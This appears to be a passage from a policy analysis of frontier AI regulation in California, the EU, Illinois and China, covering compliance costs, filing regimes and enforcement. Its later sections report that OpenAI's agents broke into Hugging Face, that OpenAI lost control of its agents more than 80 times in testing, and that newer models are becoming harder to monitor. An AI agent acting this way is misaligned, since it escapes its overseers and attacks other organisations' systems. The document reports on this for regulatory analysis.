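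Most of the direct work under California's SB 53 is writing and updating the safety framework and the reports on models, and following the framework. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Illinois now has a frontier law as well, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) from AEI, a think tank that supports mandatory transparency as a starting point. Complying with three state laws should not cost three times as much as complying with one, because a developer can write one procedure that meets the strictest deadline, though it still has to keep track of how the laws differ.

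Developers also object to what they have to reveal. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a separate law on disclosing training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). xAI wanted a court to block the law, so it had reason to describe the harm as severe. The complaint is still plausible, since a rival could learn something from a detailed list of datasets. A regulator can reduce this risk by accepting the sensitive details confidentially, but the public then has to trust the regulator to review them properly.

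Enforcement takes staff who understand the technology. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California's attorney general plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and public bodies verify their claims. California has yet to build much of the capacity to verify them. If it doesn't, taxpayers will save money but will have to rely on what companies say about their own safety practices.

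Birch has no duties under SB 53, but it may pay indirectly if Alder raises its API prices. If Alder spread a cost of €10 million over thousands of customers, each might barely notice the increase.

### How companies adapt

In China, a small company has a reason to build on a model that has already completed filing, because it can then use the lighter registration procedure. According to AppInChina's commercial guide *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, even an unmodified copy on the company's own servers needs the full filing procedure, but Qian groups such copies with apps that use an API. Until it is clear which procedure applies, a cautious company has a good reason to use a large developer's API.

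This could leave many apps dependent on a few models and exposed to their faults. But the local rewards encourage companies to file their own models. A city that pays 2 million yuan for each filing may persuade Cedar to file its own fine-tuned model, even if registering an app would be simpler. The rewards may help explain why the national list has more filings than registrations.

Rules for developers can affect how much computing they use to train models. To get below the EU's threshold for systemic risk, Alder would have to cut its training run by two thirds, and it would probably lose more money from losing customers than it saved on paperwork. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations would have to cut it by only 9%, and might well do so. The effect should therefore be strongest among developers near the threshold, who seldom have the most capable models.

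Foreign companies face a harder choice in China. Yin, Deng and colleagues write in *China Trends and Developments* (2026) that the CAC tends to be more cautious about products that rely on foreign software services or infrastructure, partly because these are outside Chinese jurisdiction. Some products are never assessed. Zhang reports that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms.

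App stores can also remove more than safety requires. Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-style apps in August 2023, and Zhang says it was acting on an order. The Interim Measures had not yet taken effect, so none of these apps could have completed the new procedure. Some may have been fraudulent or unsafe, but an order covering all of them left little opportunity to identify which.

### What regulators have done so far

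China has acted against far more AI products than the EU or the American states have, including more than 14,000 in the campaign described earlier. It has also sanctioned ByteDance's services over labelling. Yin and colleagues warn that a public service without the required filing may have to close, particularly if it has many users or produces illegal content. They also cite the prosecution of AlienChat's founder as a sign of tougher enforcement.

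These cases are fairly easy to prove. An inspector can check whether a service is on the list and save a picture that has no label. Vaguer duties have been harder to enforce. The Carnegie Endowment cites an earlier rule that required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy", which was too vague to apply. China's record therefore shows that a government can police thousands of services for visible faults, but it is much weaker evidence that the same officials could judge whether a developer had contained a dangerous model.

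The EU and California both faced that harder problem after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

| 2026 | European Commission | California |
|---|---|---|
| August | First formal questions to developers of general-purpose models | Formal investigation of the break-in |
| September | Spokesman raises the possibility of recalling models | Subpoena to OpenAI |
| October | Confirms questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents | Investigation continues |
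| November | Requests more details from both companies | Lawsuit against OpenAI |

The Commission's first requests covered the safety of the most advanced models, as well as copyright and transparency. TIC's en la Web says that the copyright and transparency questions were aimed especially at developers that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their incidents, but the AI Office judged these insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

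In November the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where in the EU they had effects, and what the companies had changed. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Three campaign groups, along with two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to go further, with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The Commission has not yet shown that it can check the companies' answers, though three months of questions is not long for a new regulator.

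The Hugging Face break-in triggered none of the disclosure duties in California's law for frontier developers, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise confidential information. These changes would have covered the break-in, but perhaps not an agent that damaged only OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI had an interest in what the law covered and in its competitors having to report similar incidents.

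A possible breach that is easier to check came to light in September, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a framework promising to place each new model in a risk tier for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. It then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any of these tiers.

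OpenAI says it is confident that it complies, and it assessed the models under a different internal framework. The Midas Project replies that this framework has no category for loss of control. Officials could settle much of the dispute by comparing OpenAI's promise with its records. Three violations would cost OpenAI only $3 million, even at the maximum penalty.

California used older and broader laws to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state alleges that hundreds of agents took part in an attack lasting about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company. It also says that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80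 times during testing, but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents.

OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It says it has published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet decided who is right. The dispute over the subpoenas shows how much an investigator depends on a developer for evidence about models that no outsider has used.

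*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the state is seeking penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe up to $200,000. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI had misled. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices and change how it operates. An order to contain and monitor its models properly during testing could cost OpenAI far more than the penalties, and the state would need people who could tell whether the company was complying.
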